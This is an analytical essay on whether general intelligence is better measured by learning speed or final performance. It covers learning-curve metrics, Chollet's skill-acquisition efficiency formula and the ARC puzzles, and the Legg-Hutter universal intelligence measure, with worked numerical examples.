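# Learning speed versus final performance as a measure of general intelligence

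## Learning curves and the numbers taken from them

People who study general intelligence, in humans or machines, mostly define it as the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Two measurements can serve as evidence of it. Final performance is how well a system does after training for as long as is practical. Learning speed is measured by how little experience the system needs before it does well at something new. AI researchers have used both, often on the same video games, and the two can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

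Whether a person or a program is the better player of a game depends on how much each has played when the score is taken. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports that two of its authors tried Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo, after watching about two minutes of expert play. Within 15 to 20 minutes of practice, each had a session well above 4,335 points, the average of the professional player used as the human benchmark. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, trained on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of non-stop play per game. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) gives its median score as 731%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%. The comparison is loose because it sets one game against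 a median over 57.

A learning curve plots performance against the experience received so far. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the idea to the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 recorded how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. Experience, also called samples, can be measured in repetitions, labelled examples, game frames or hours of play. One machine example is an improved variant of DQN, the program that in 2015 learned 49 Atari games from the screen image. On Frostbite, the variant scored below 3.5% of a professional player's score after 2 hours of play (random play gets about 1.5%), 19% after 116 hours, 46% after 231, and 83% when training stopped after 924.

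DQN also replays each stored frame about eight times, and replays do not count as new experience. Some researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of performance against repeated passes over old data, but Viering and Loog call that a "training curve". For programs that learn from labelled examples, they define the learning curve as the expected error on fresh cases after training on n randomly drawn examples, plotted against n. The error is averaged over many such draws because a single draw can be lucky. This curve falls as the learner improves, whereas a curve of game scores rises.

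The game-playing programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward (in a game, points) and a new state. Over many steps it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this is harder than learning from labelled examples. The learner's own actions determine which data it sees, and it observes only the immediate reward although its aim is the long-run total. The learner also practises and performs at the same time, so trying doubtful moves (exploration) leaves less time for the best moves it already knows (exploitation).

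Asymptotic performance is the level at which a learner settles once further experience no longer helps. It can be hard to tell whether a learner has reached this level, and reaching it may take prohibitively long, as Taylor and Stone (2009) point out in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. Researchers therefore usually report final performance, the score when they stopped the training. Learning speed is how fast performance rises, whether measured against time, experience or something else. Sample efficiency is measured only against experience, by how little of it a learner needs to reach a given level. A learner can be fast in elapsed time but very slow in frames, as in one run where MuZero got through more than ten years' worth of play in 12 hours on powerful hardware.

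### Two learners, one game

Suppose two learners take up the same game. After n hours of play, learner A scores 100(1 − exp(−n/10)) and learner B scores 200(1 − exp(−n/100)). Both start at zero and approach a ceiling, which is 100 for A and 200 for B. The number under n sets the pace, so A gets 63% of the way to its ceiling in 10 hours, while B takes 100 hours to get 63% of the way to its own. The learners are invented, but Viering and Loog list an exponential approach to a ceiling as one of the standard forms for fitting real learning curves, though more of the studies they review favour a power law.

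At the start, A gains about 10 points an hour and B about 2. The curves cross near 69 hours, at a score just under 100, and B stays ahead after that. The table lists the main ways to turn these curves into single numbers. Regret and the count in the last row are based on a maximum possible score of 200.

| Measure | Learner A | Learner B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score after 10 hours | 63 | 19 |
| Score after 50 hours | 99 | 79 |
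| Score after 100 hours | 100 | 126 |
| Score after 500 hours | 100 | 199 |
| Hours to reach 80 points | 16 | 51 |
| Hours to reach 120 points | never | 92 |
| Area under the curve, 50 hours | 4,007 | 2,131 |
| Area under the curve, 500 hours | 49,000 | 80,135 |
| Regret after 50 hours | 5,993 | 7,869 |
| Regret after 500 hours | 51,000 | 19,865 |
| Hours spent more than 10 points below the best score | no limit | 300 |

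The simplest measure is the score at a fixed budget, which is the amount of experience a benchmark allows before it scores the learner. A leads by 20 points with a budget of 50 hours, but B leads by 26 with a budget of 100 hours.

Alternatively, one can fix the score and measure the experience needed to reach it. Dorner defines sample efficiency this way, as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. The advantage is that needing twice as many samples for the same score is plainly half the efficiency, whereas nobody knows whether twice the score means playing twice as well. But the result depends on which score is chosen. A is 4.7 times as sample-efficient as B at 20 points, 3.2 times at 80 points, and only 1.5 times at 99 points (46 hours against 68). At 120 points there is no ratio, because A never reaches that score. Taylor and Stone,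 who call the measure time to threshold, concede that the choice of threshold may be arbitrary. They add that a range of thresholds is more representative, but the result is then another curve instead of a single number.

The area under the learning curve adds up performance over the whole run. In reinforcement learning it is the total reward collected during training. After 50 hours A has nearly twice B's area, and after 500 hours B has well over one and a half times A's. B plays better than A from 69 hours on, but A has the larger area until about 141 hours, because B first has to make up its early deficit. Viering and Loog object that averaging over sample sizes amounts to assuming they are all equally likely, which they find curious. Taylor and Stone recommend the measure for tasks with a definite duration, and they describe the same reversal, in which a quick learner, given long enough,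 collects less in total than a slow one with a slightly higher plateau.

Taylor and Stone also define the jumpstart, a higher score at the very beginning of a new task thanks to earlier learning on another one. A and B both begin at zero, so neither has any. Suppose A first learns a similar game, and so begins the new one at the score it would otherwise have reached after five hours. Its jumpstart is 39 points, and it reaches 80 after 11 hours instead of 16. Its ceiling is still 100. If the earlier game took five hours and those hours are counted, A still needs 16 hours to reach 80. Taylor and Stone distinguish between counting the earlier hours and leaving them out, and report that most of the methods they survey leave them out. The jumpstart also doesn't measure learning on the new task, since it is taken before that learning begins. They also list a ratio, which is the extra area under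 the learning curve that earlier learning brings, divided by the area without it. For A, the same head start gives a ratio of 68% at 10 hours, 10% at 50 hours and under 1% at 500.

Theorists of reinforcement learning mostly work with regret and sample complexity. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define both for learning in episodes, such as complete games. In episode k the learner falls short of the best possible expected score by some gap Δₖ. Regret after T episodes is the sum of the gaps, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T. With the best score fixed at 200, the regret of A or B is 200 times the hours played, minus the area under its learning curve, so regret and area always rank the two learners the same way. Regret also adds a reference point, the best possible score. A's regret keeps rising by 100 points for every hour of play, while B's levels off at 20,000. This difference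 matters most in theoretical work, because a learner whose regret grows in proportion to time never closes the gap.

Kakade defines sample complexity as the amount of data a learner must collect to meet a stated standard of performance. When the learner can practise on a simulator, the standard is a policy within some tolerance ε of the best, found with high probability, and the measure is the number of calls to the simulator. When the learner has only one continuous stretch of experience, Kakade counts the time steps at which its expected reward from then on is more than ε below what was attainable. He calls this count the sample complexity of exploration, and proves that for problems with finitely many states a suitable algorithm can keep it under a fixed limit however long the run. The comparison at each step starts from the learner's current situation, so an early mistake that permanently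 closes off the good part of the environment does not keep adding to the count.

In the example, a tolerance of 10 points gives B a count of 300 hours and A an infinite count. A tolerance of 120 points gives A 16 hours and B 51, the same as the 80-point threshold does. On a curve that only rises, a tolerance of ε is equivalent to a threshold set ε points below the top.

Dann and colleagues show that low regret does not guarantee few mistakes, or the reverse. With the tolerance at 120 points, A stops making mistakes after 16 hours, but its regret grows without limit. A learner can also keep its regret small and still make serious mistakes infinitely often, provided they become rare enough. They also prove that no algorithm can have both kinds of guarantee on every problem, even when the problem is a choice between two slot machines. To keep expected regret growing more slowly than time, the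 learner has to keep going back to the machine that looks worse, in case its judgment was wrong. If its judgment was right, each return is another mistake. They propose a stricter standard that limits the number of mistakes at every tolerance at once, with high probability. An algorithm that meets it converges to the best policy and also has low regret with high probability.

So "A learns faster than B" is incomplete without a budget or a threshold, and in the example a small change in either can reverse it. Two numbers for each learner, the ceiling and the pace, describe these curves completely, but only because the formulas are so simple.

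### Curves that cross and curves that dip

The choice of measure matters because learning curves often cross. If one learner's curve lay above the other's throughout, the two would rank the same on every measure. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with decision trees, a more flexible one. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. In another comparison, the curves for logistic regression and naive Bayes, also a simple classifier, crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Some papers report that curves do not cross, but in at least one case the datasets may have been too small to reach the crossing point.

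A flexible learner starts slowly because it has more to estimate, while a simple one soon gets as far as its assumptions allow. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, makes this precise for reinforcement learning with a known result about regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best guarantee over K episodes is about d√K + √d·I·K, where d is the number of features the learner uses to describe its situation and I is the error that remains because those features cannot fit the task exactly. For a small learner with 4 features and an error of 0.05, the formula gives a regret of 120 after 400 episodes and 104,000 after a million. For a large learner with 16 features and no error, it gives 320 and 16,000. The large learner has the lower regret after about 14,400 episodes.

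These are guarantees for the hardest problems in a class, and they do not predict what happens in a particular game. But Korkmaz also finds the reversal in Atari experiments. With 100,000 decisions per game, a fairly simple program design from 2016 reached a median of 23% of the human score. IQN, a more elaborate design that does better when training runs to 200 million frames, reached 5%. *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar reversal for methods that assume a simple hidden structure in the task. On one simulated control problem, these methods gave a reasonable estimate from too few samples to run the ordinary method at all. With many samples, they lost this advantage and could do worse than the ordinary method.

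Real learners also sometimes get worse with practice, unlike the two invented ones. Viering and Loog describe two main patterns. In peaking, the error falls, climbs to a peak and falls again. In dipping, performance improves, then deteriorates and never recovers, however much data the learner gets. Dipping can happen when the learner's model cannot represent the true pattern in the data and its training optimises something other than the score used to judge it.

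*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how common this is outside constructed examples, using curves for some two dozen standard classifiers on 72 curated datasets. It counted a violation only where a strict statistical test confirmed it. Of the curves, 14.3% either got worse somewhere with more data or broke the rule of diminishing returns. Dipping affected 7.1% and peaking 4.4%. The paper on an earlier version of the database, which had a quarter as many training sizes, concluded that the large majority of curves are well behaved. That still holds, but the violations were concentrated in certain classifiers, affecting only 1.5% of decision-tree curves but 58% of those for one type of support vector machine. The classifiers ran at their default settings on tables of data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a game-playing program's curve would dip.

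Dips complicate most of the measures above. A learner can reach 80 points, fall below that and perhaps reach it again, so the hours it takes to first reach 80 don't show how long it takes to stay there. Its final performance may also be well below its best. Kakade's count works better here because every drop beyond the tolerance adds to it.

Crossings also cause a practical problem. Successive halving, a common way to save computation when choosing among many learners, trains all of them on a little data, drops the worst, gives the rest more data, and repeats. Yan and colleagues tried it on five learners whose curves rarely cross, and it nearly always picked the best or second-best. It did so less often on five learners whose curves often cross, because a learner that would have finished first can be among the worst in an early round.

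## The argument that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills

A learning curve starts when practice on a task starts, so it leaves out what the learner already knew. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that a measure of intelligence has to include this prior knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before. Prior knowledge is any useful information the system has before it encounters the task, whether from evolution, a designer or earlier training.

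### From chess to a definition

The argument draws heavily on chess. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what the game demands of a player, including reasoning, search, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Researchers hoped that a machine champion would need all of these. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves. In Chollet's account, researchers then realised that they had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thought. Neither the program nor its method was useful beyond similar board games.

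Playing chess well is evidence of general ability in a person because nobody is born knowing the game, so the player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things. Deep Blue's engineers built its chess skill into it, so its play is evidence of their ability. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof, which are not intelligent however good the proof is.

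Deep Blue's skill came almost entirely from prior knowledge, but skill can also come almost entirely from experience. For example, a program could keep a table of every game situation it has met, each with a good response, and answer a new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice in a simulator, such a program could in principle play any video game well. Its performance in a really different situation would depend on its rule for judging similarity, which adding entries to the table does not improve.

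Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked much like this table. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the team game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

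So developers can raise a score by adding knowledge or practice without making the system any better at handling the unfamiliar. Chollet says they can "buy" any amount of skill. This is true of games, where a simulator can generate as much data as developers need. It is less true elsewhere, and he cites a study of self-driving in which 30 million training situations were too few for a network that learned only from examples. But his point still applies to companies' claims that their victories in games were steps towards general intelligence.

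Chollet wants to measure generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those met before. It ranges from weak, as when a program sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many such photographs, to strong, as when a person copes with a task that shares only abstract features with anything in the past. In judging whether a situation is new, he counts the developers' experience as well as the system's. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but only because its programmer had worked out how to solve them and written the method into the program. Testing on more tasks does not help if developers can prepare for every one, and Chollet criticises collections such as the Atari games for this reason.

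Someone could accept all this and still judge systems by final performance, as long as the tasks stay secret until the test. Secrecy keeps developers from preparing a system for those particular tasks. But a system that can practise without limit once the test begins can still fill its table of answers, so the tester also has to limit or count the practice. Where practice is already scarce, hiding the tasks matters more than counting the practice.

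Chollet states the resulting comparison in two ways. In the first, two systems with similar prior knowledge get similar practice on unfamiliar tasks, and the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. In the second, the tester fixes a level of skill that both can reach, and the more intelligent one gets there with less experience. The first compares scores after a fixed amount of experience and the second compares the experience needed to reach a threshold, so they can rank the same two learners in opposite orders. Chollet warns against comparing the efficiency of systems that end at vastly different skill levels. Following this advice avoids the contradiction, but it also rules out comparing a quick learner with a low ceiling to a slow one with a high ceiling.

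### The formula

Chollet's formal definition separates the learner, which he calls an intelligent system, from what it produces, which he calls a skill program. For a game-playing neural network, the training procedure is the system and the trained network is the skill program. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training is the curriculum, C. The final skill program is then tested on its own in new situations. Its average score is its skill, and θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, T.

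Everything else is measured in bits. In algorithmic information theory, the information in a string of symbols s is the length of the shortest program that prints it, written H(s). H is small for a million zeros, which a short loop can print, and about a million for a million coin tosses. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given r as input. Changing the programming language changes H by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches skill θ on the task. Each of the next three quantities is a fraction of H(Sol).

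Priors, P, are the share of the solution already present in S₀, the system before training:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

Knowledge that has no bearing on the task barely counts, so a system is not at a disadvantage merely for being large.

Experience, E, adds up the useful news in each step of training. If Sₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives, then

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dₜ)] / H(Sol)

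Chollet's measure of experience excludes noise and repeats of information the system has already absorbed. Information it failed to absorb counts again each time the system receives it. Suppose a quick learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps of a fixed curriculum, while a slow learner needs the first 100. Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the quick learner, even if the curriculum continues, and 100 for the slow one.

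Generalisation difficulty, GD, compares the solution with TrainSol, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, S₀) / H(Sol)

This fraction is the share of the solution that the training solution and the initial system together leave unexplained. Chollet describes it as the share they do explain, but only the unexplained share fits his remark that a task has zero difficulty if the training solution already works in the evaluation.

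He illustrates the gap with points on a line. A learner trains on −0.75, labelled False, and 0.15, labelled True. The shortest rule that fits is "greater than zero", but it gives the wrong answer for a third point, −0.1, whose label is True. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest rule discarded information in the training data that was useful for classifying the third point.

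The intelligence of the system is then

I = Avg over T of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)]

Pr(C) is the probability that training follows curriculum C. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to θ, so a learner that reaches θ half the time receives about half the credit. ω is the value the tester places on solving the task, and it also makes scores on different tasks comparable. The formula then averages over the scope, which is the range of tasks the tester has chosen. A second version of the formula replaces θ with the highest skill the system can reach. Final performance is a multiplier in that version, so a high enough maximum skill can make up for slow learning.

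### Two systems and a solution of 1,000 bits

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 200 of those bits and system B with 600. Both always reach θ and end up with the whole solution, and ω · θ equals 1. The shortest program that handles the training situations contains 700 of the bits. The other 300 are also in the training data, like the stored points above, but that program doesn't need them.

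A has to get 800 bits from experience and B has to get 400. If neither wastes anything, A has P = 0.2 and E = 0.8, while B has P = 0.6 and E = 0.4. The sum is 1 for both, and it would be 1 for any other starting knowledge. A learner that keeps every useful bit begins each step lacking exactly what it still lacked after the previous step's data. The terms of E therefore cancel in pairs, leaving the bits it lacked at the start minus the bits it lacks at the end. Adding the bits it had at the start gives the whole solution, less anything still missing. Leaving aside small constants and lucky guesses, and allowing for waste,

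P + E = 1 − m + w

Here m is the share of the solution that the system still lacks at the end, and w is the share that it encountered but did not absorb, counted once for each encounter. Starting knowledge has dropped out of the expression. Chollet does not work through such a case. Two systems that both solve the task can therefore differ in priors plus experience only through waste or through a part of the shortest solution that one of them never acquires.

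The table gives four cases. In those marked "overlap", the training solution includes everything that A and B know at the start, so GD is 0.30 for both. In the case marked "spread", their knowledge covers all parts of the solution evenly, so A already has 60 of the 300 bits that the training solution lacks, and B has 180.

| Case | System | P | E | P + E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
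| No waste, overlap | A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No waste, spread | A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Equal experience, overlap | A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Both need three showings of each missing bit, overlap | A | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| | B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

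Chollet writes that if two systems reach the same skill with the same experience, the one with less prior knowledge is more intelligent. The formula gives the same ranking when experience is equal, with a score of 0.30 for A and 0.21 for B. B scores lower because it lacked only 400 bits but took 800 bits of experience to learn them.

If neither system wastes anything, the ranking depends entirely on GD. A scores twice as high as B when their knowledge is spread evenly, but they tie when it overlaps with the training solution, because B's extra 400 bits then don't lower its score.

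If each missing bit takes three showings, the order reverses and B leads by 0.17 to 0.12, although the two are equally good at absorbing information. B has fewer bits left to learn, so it wastes less experience. With spread knowledge, A would lead again, by 0.09 to 0.07. So the formula contradicts the prose in some cases but not others. Dividing by priors plus experience mostly measures waste. Prior knowledge reliably lowers a system's score only where it covers something that the training solution leaves out.

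When m is large, a system's score can also rise for a reason unrelated to how well it learns. If the system wins a game with a strategy quite unlike the one in the shortest winning program, it still lacks much of that program at the end, so P + E falls below 1, which raises the score.

E also differs from the frame counts used to measure experience in game benchmarks. If a player wanders for a million frames that carry no information about the solution, the frame count rises by a million but E stays the same. The formula therefore does not measure how well a system finds informative frames, which is a large part of the difficulty in reinforcement learning.

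### Objections and replies

No program can compute H for every string, so nobody can work out P, E or GD exactly for a real task. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research and says people can find computable approximations to it. To compare systems, he advises choosing ones with similar prior knowledge, stating what knowledge the test assumes, and counting the experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. He also hoped to estimate generalisation difficulty from how hard people find a task. His advice on comparisons is sensible, but one hardly needs the formula to follow it, because with prior knowledge equal and the skill level fixed, the comparison measures ordinary sample efficiency. The advice is of little help in comparing a person with a program whose prior knowledge is of a quite different kind.

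The result also depends on which tasks the tester includes and how much weight each one gets. If one system scores 0.3 on grid puzzles and 0.1 on card games, and another does the reverse, the weights determine which counts as more intelligent. Chollet accepts this and rejects the single absolute scale that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, so a method can beat chance only by suiting some problems better than others.

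He admits that "every possible problem" is a much wider set than the problems our universe presents, so the theorem alone does not settle the matter. He also draws an analogy with physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and throwing would correlate, and it makes sense to call someone fit in general, yet the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. I don't see how this resolves a disagreement between two testers who choose different weights, and there may be no way to resolve it. A score of this kind should be reported with its list of tasks and weights.

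A harder objection is that a test limited to human tasks and human priors measures likeness to humans. Chollet replies that people can only meaningfully assess tasks that relate to human life, and that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He does not deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or have value. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs his tests, also defends the focus on humans in *ARC-AGI Series*, on the grounds that the human mind is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible.

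Part of the objection still holds. A system can solve human tasks without using human methods, so a high score need not mean that it thinks like a person. But Chollet concedes that a system without the assumed priors starts at a disadvantage. ARC Prize also deliberately picks tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. These tasks help researchers find what AI still lacks, but they will make AI look less general than a neutral sample of tasks would.

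Finally, a system that could already do everything would count as unintelligent, because its GD, and therefore its score, would be zero on every task. Chollet intends this, since he attributes skill to the finished program and intelligence to the process that produced it. Scores are averaged over tasks, so a system that already knows only some of them can still earn credit on the others. But a system that knows everything and a system that can learn nothing both score zero, so someone choosing which to use would also need a measure of skill.

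Chollet does not want to count a learner's general learning strategies as priors, because they are the intelligence under test. But S₀ includes the whole initial system, including its learning rules, so a learning rule counts as prior knowledge to the extent that it contains information about the tasks' solutions. Chollet grants that the boundary between general strategies and the priors he does want to count is subjective.

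### Puzzles that fix the experience

As nobody can compute priors and experience, Chollet tried to hold them constant with a set of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and draw the right output for a new grid. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge", which infants may be born with. It covers the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that agents pursue goals, along with basic number and geometry. Most of the puzzles are handmade and 200 are private, to keep developers from generating unlimited practice puzzles or preparing for the test. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures final performance after very few examples. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop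 and colleagues, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. The number of examples per puzzle is still fixed, but prior knowledge is not. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with a pretrained language model of 176 billion parameters. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard. The two differ in size and much else, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to pretraining. Chollet argued in 2019 that systems with more prior knowledge than a test assumes should not take it, a rule that would exclude the larger model.

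The human baseline is also imprecise. Chollet's evidence that people could solve every puzzle was that at least one of three people with high IQs solved each one. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet also acknowledged that nobody had shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else.

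Two designs he suggested come closer to his definition because they measure how much experience a solver needs instead of fixing the amount. In one, a solver keeps asking for new examples of a puzzle until it reliably solves them, and the score is the amount of feedback it needed. In the other, a program trains on one game and then learns variants that its developers have never seen. A program trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends, another game in the genre. The score would be the experience it needs to reach a set level, adjusted for how much each new game differs from the old one. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with unfamiliar games and counts the player's moves.

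## The case for judging by what a system can do in the end

Chollet's definition gives a system less credit for a skill the more prior knowledge and practice went into it. A hospital choosing between two programs that read X-rays has little reason to discount skill this way. It will want the one that misses fewer tumours, even if that program trained on a hundred times as many images.

The hospital's case is stronger because a trained program can be copied. Once OpenAI Five had learned to play Dota 2, OpenAI could load it onto any suitable computer, whereas each new human player has to start from the beginning. Spread across a million copies, the program's 45,000 years of practice come to about 400 hours each. If a person needs 1,000 hours to become good at the game, a million people need more than twice as much practice in total as the program did.

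Spreading the cost of training over many copies works only for skills that the copies will use in the same form. Someone who wants a program to learn one firm's filing system gains little from copying the program. The system also needs enough experience to learn from, which is easy to supply for a game and impossible for a disease that has had 40 patients. Finally, the argument is about cost rather than intelligence, since making a million copies of a pocket calculator lowers the design cost per copy without making the calculator more intelligent.

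Risk assessment gives a more direct reason to judge a system by its ability. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for judging its effects. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define several dangerous types of AI purely by ability. "Pandemic AI", for example, can engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Such a system would be just as dangerous if it had learned slowly. But learning speed affects how long a safety test stays valid. Morris and colleagues expect that a system able to learn new skills may advance faster, so a quick learner could soon have an ability that an earlier test did not find.

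There is also a philosophical argument that an ability and how it was acquired are different properties. Suppose one pianist learned a sonata in five months and another in five years. The slower one may well play it better, and may also end up with a wider repertoire, since flexible learners tend to start slowly. IQN, the Atari program that trails a simpler design early in training but does better in long runs, is evidence that slow starters can end up more capable. Showing that they end up more general would require testing them on tasks they had not trained on.

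How long each pianist took is still informative, because the one who took five months will probably learn the next sonata sooner. So the dispute is partly about whether "intelligence" should refer to how well someone plays or how fast they learn.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known formal definition based on performance turns out to count both. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through dozens of existing definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent and its environment exchange actions, observations and rewards, as in reinforcement learning. The formula is

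Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe. V is the total reward the agent can expect from an environment over the whole run, and no environment can give more than 1 in total. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of quantity as Chollet's H. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

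By this measure Deep Blue scores very low. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it has little weight, and the program earns almost no reward in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since K, like H, is uncomputable, but Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the measure into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

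Legg and Hutter did not want to credit ability that takes a very long time to develop. They point out that solving a problem in the very long run may need little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions can be enough. They also say their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data, though how strictly it does so depends on when the environment gives rewards.

They introduce the problem with two agents. One, here called the settler, quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other, the explorer, experiments for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then knows how to get 1.0 every time. The table shows these agents in five environments, each with a maximum total reward of 1. The settler gets 90% of the reward available in each cycle. The explorer gets 20% of it in the first 80 cycles and all of it after that.

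| How the environment pays | Settler | Explorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ½ in the first cycle, ¼ in the second, and so on | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 100 equal payments | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 equal payments | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 equal payments | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One payment, in cycle 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The explorer loses only the reward available while it is exploring. That is nearly all the reward in the first row and none in the last, where the explorer would score the same if it had needed one cycle instead of 80. With equal payments, the explorer scores higher once there are more than 640 of them.

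Which agent counts as more intelligent then depends on the weights. Suppose the only environments are those in the first and last rows, and their shortest programs are 5 and 8 bits long. The settler's total is 0.0316 and the explorer's is 0.0102. If the lengths are swapped, the explorer scores higher, with 0.0320 to the settler's 0.0316. Program lengths depend to some extent on the programming language, or "reference machine", so the ranking can too. Legg and Hutter concede this, but expect the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

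Universal intelligence is closer to the area under a learning curve than to a measure of final performance, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it as the value an agent achieves from the starting time. Slow learning lowers an agent's score in much the same way that it adds to regret. But the score covers only what happens after the run begins. Whatever the agent learned earlier is already part of π, and the formula deducts nothing for it. A fresh copy of a trained program therefore gets full credit for its skill, as the copying argument implies it should, whereas Chollet wants the opposite.

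Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that about 16 of the simplest environments would account for about 95% of the weight. They also argue that the cap on total reward makes agents hasty. An environment that gives most of its reward in late cycles usually takes a longer program to describe, so the environments that count most tend to give their reward early, as in the first row of the table. If they are right, the formula will often score a quick learner above one that ends up better. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

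### Counting computation and the clock

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, made two changes to the formula. The first replaces the preference for simple environments with weights for the environments and goals that a particular kind of agent is likely to meet. The second divides by the resources the agent uses. In the notation of *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), where Goertzel restates the definition, and leaving out some subscripts, it reads

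Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(T) · η(Q) · V / Q

Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal g in that environment. τ(T) is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. V is the reward the agent can expect in that time, and η(Q) is the probability that it uses Q units of resources. Q combines computing time, memory and energy but not experience, so an agent could watch a million games and still do well if it did little computing about each one.

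Dividing by Q can have the odd effect of ranking a feeble program above much more capable ones. If the settler earns 0.9 with 10 units of computation and the explorer earns 1.0 with 100 units, they score 0.09 and 0.01, while a program that earns only 0.1 with one unit scores 0.1. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating achievement and resource use as separate objectives and looking for the best trade-offs between them. That avoids the problem but no longer produces a single score.

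Legg and Hutter had already argued against including resources in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against dividing by Q, but it has less force against counting experience, because a rat that needed a thousand times as many lessons as a person would not have human-level learning ability.

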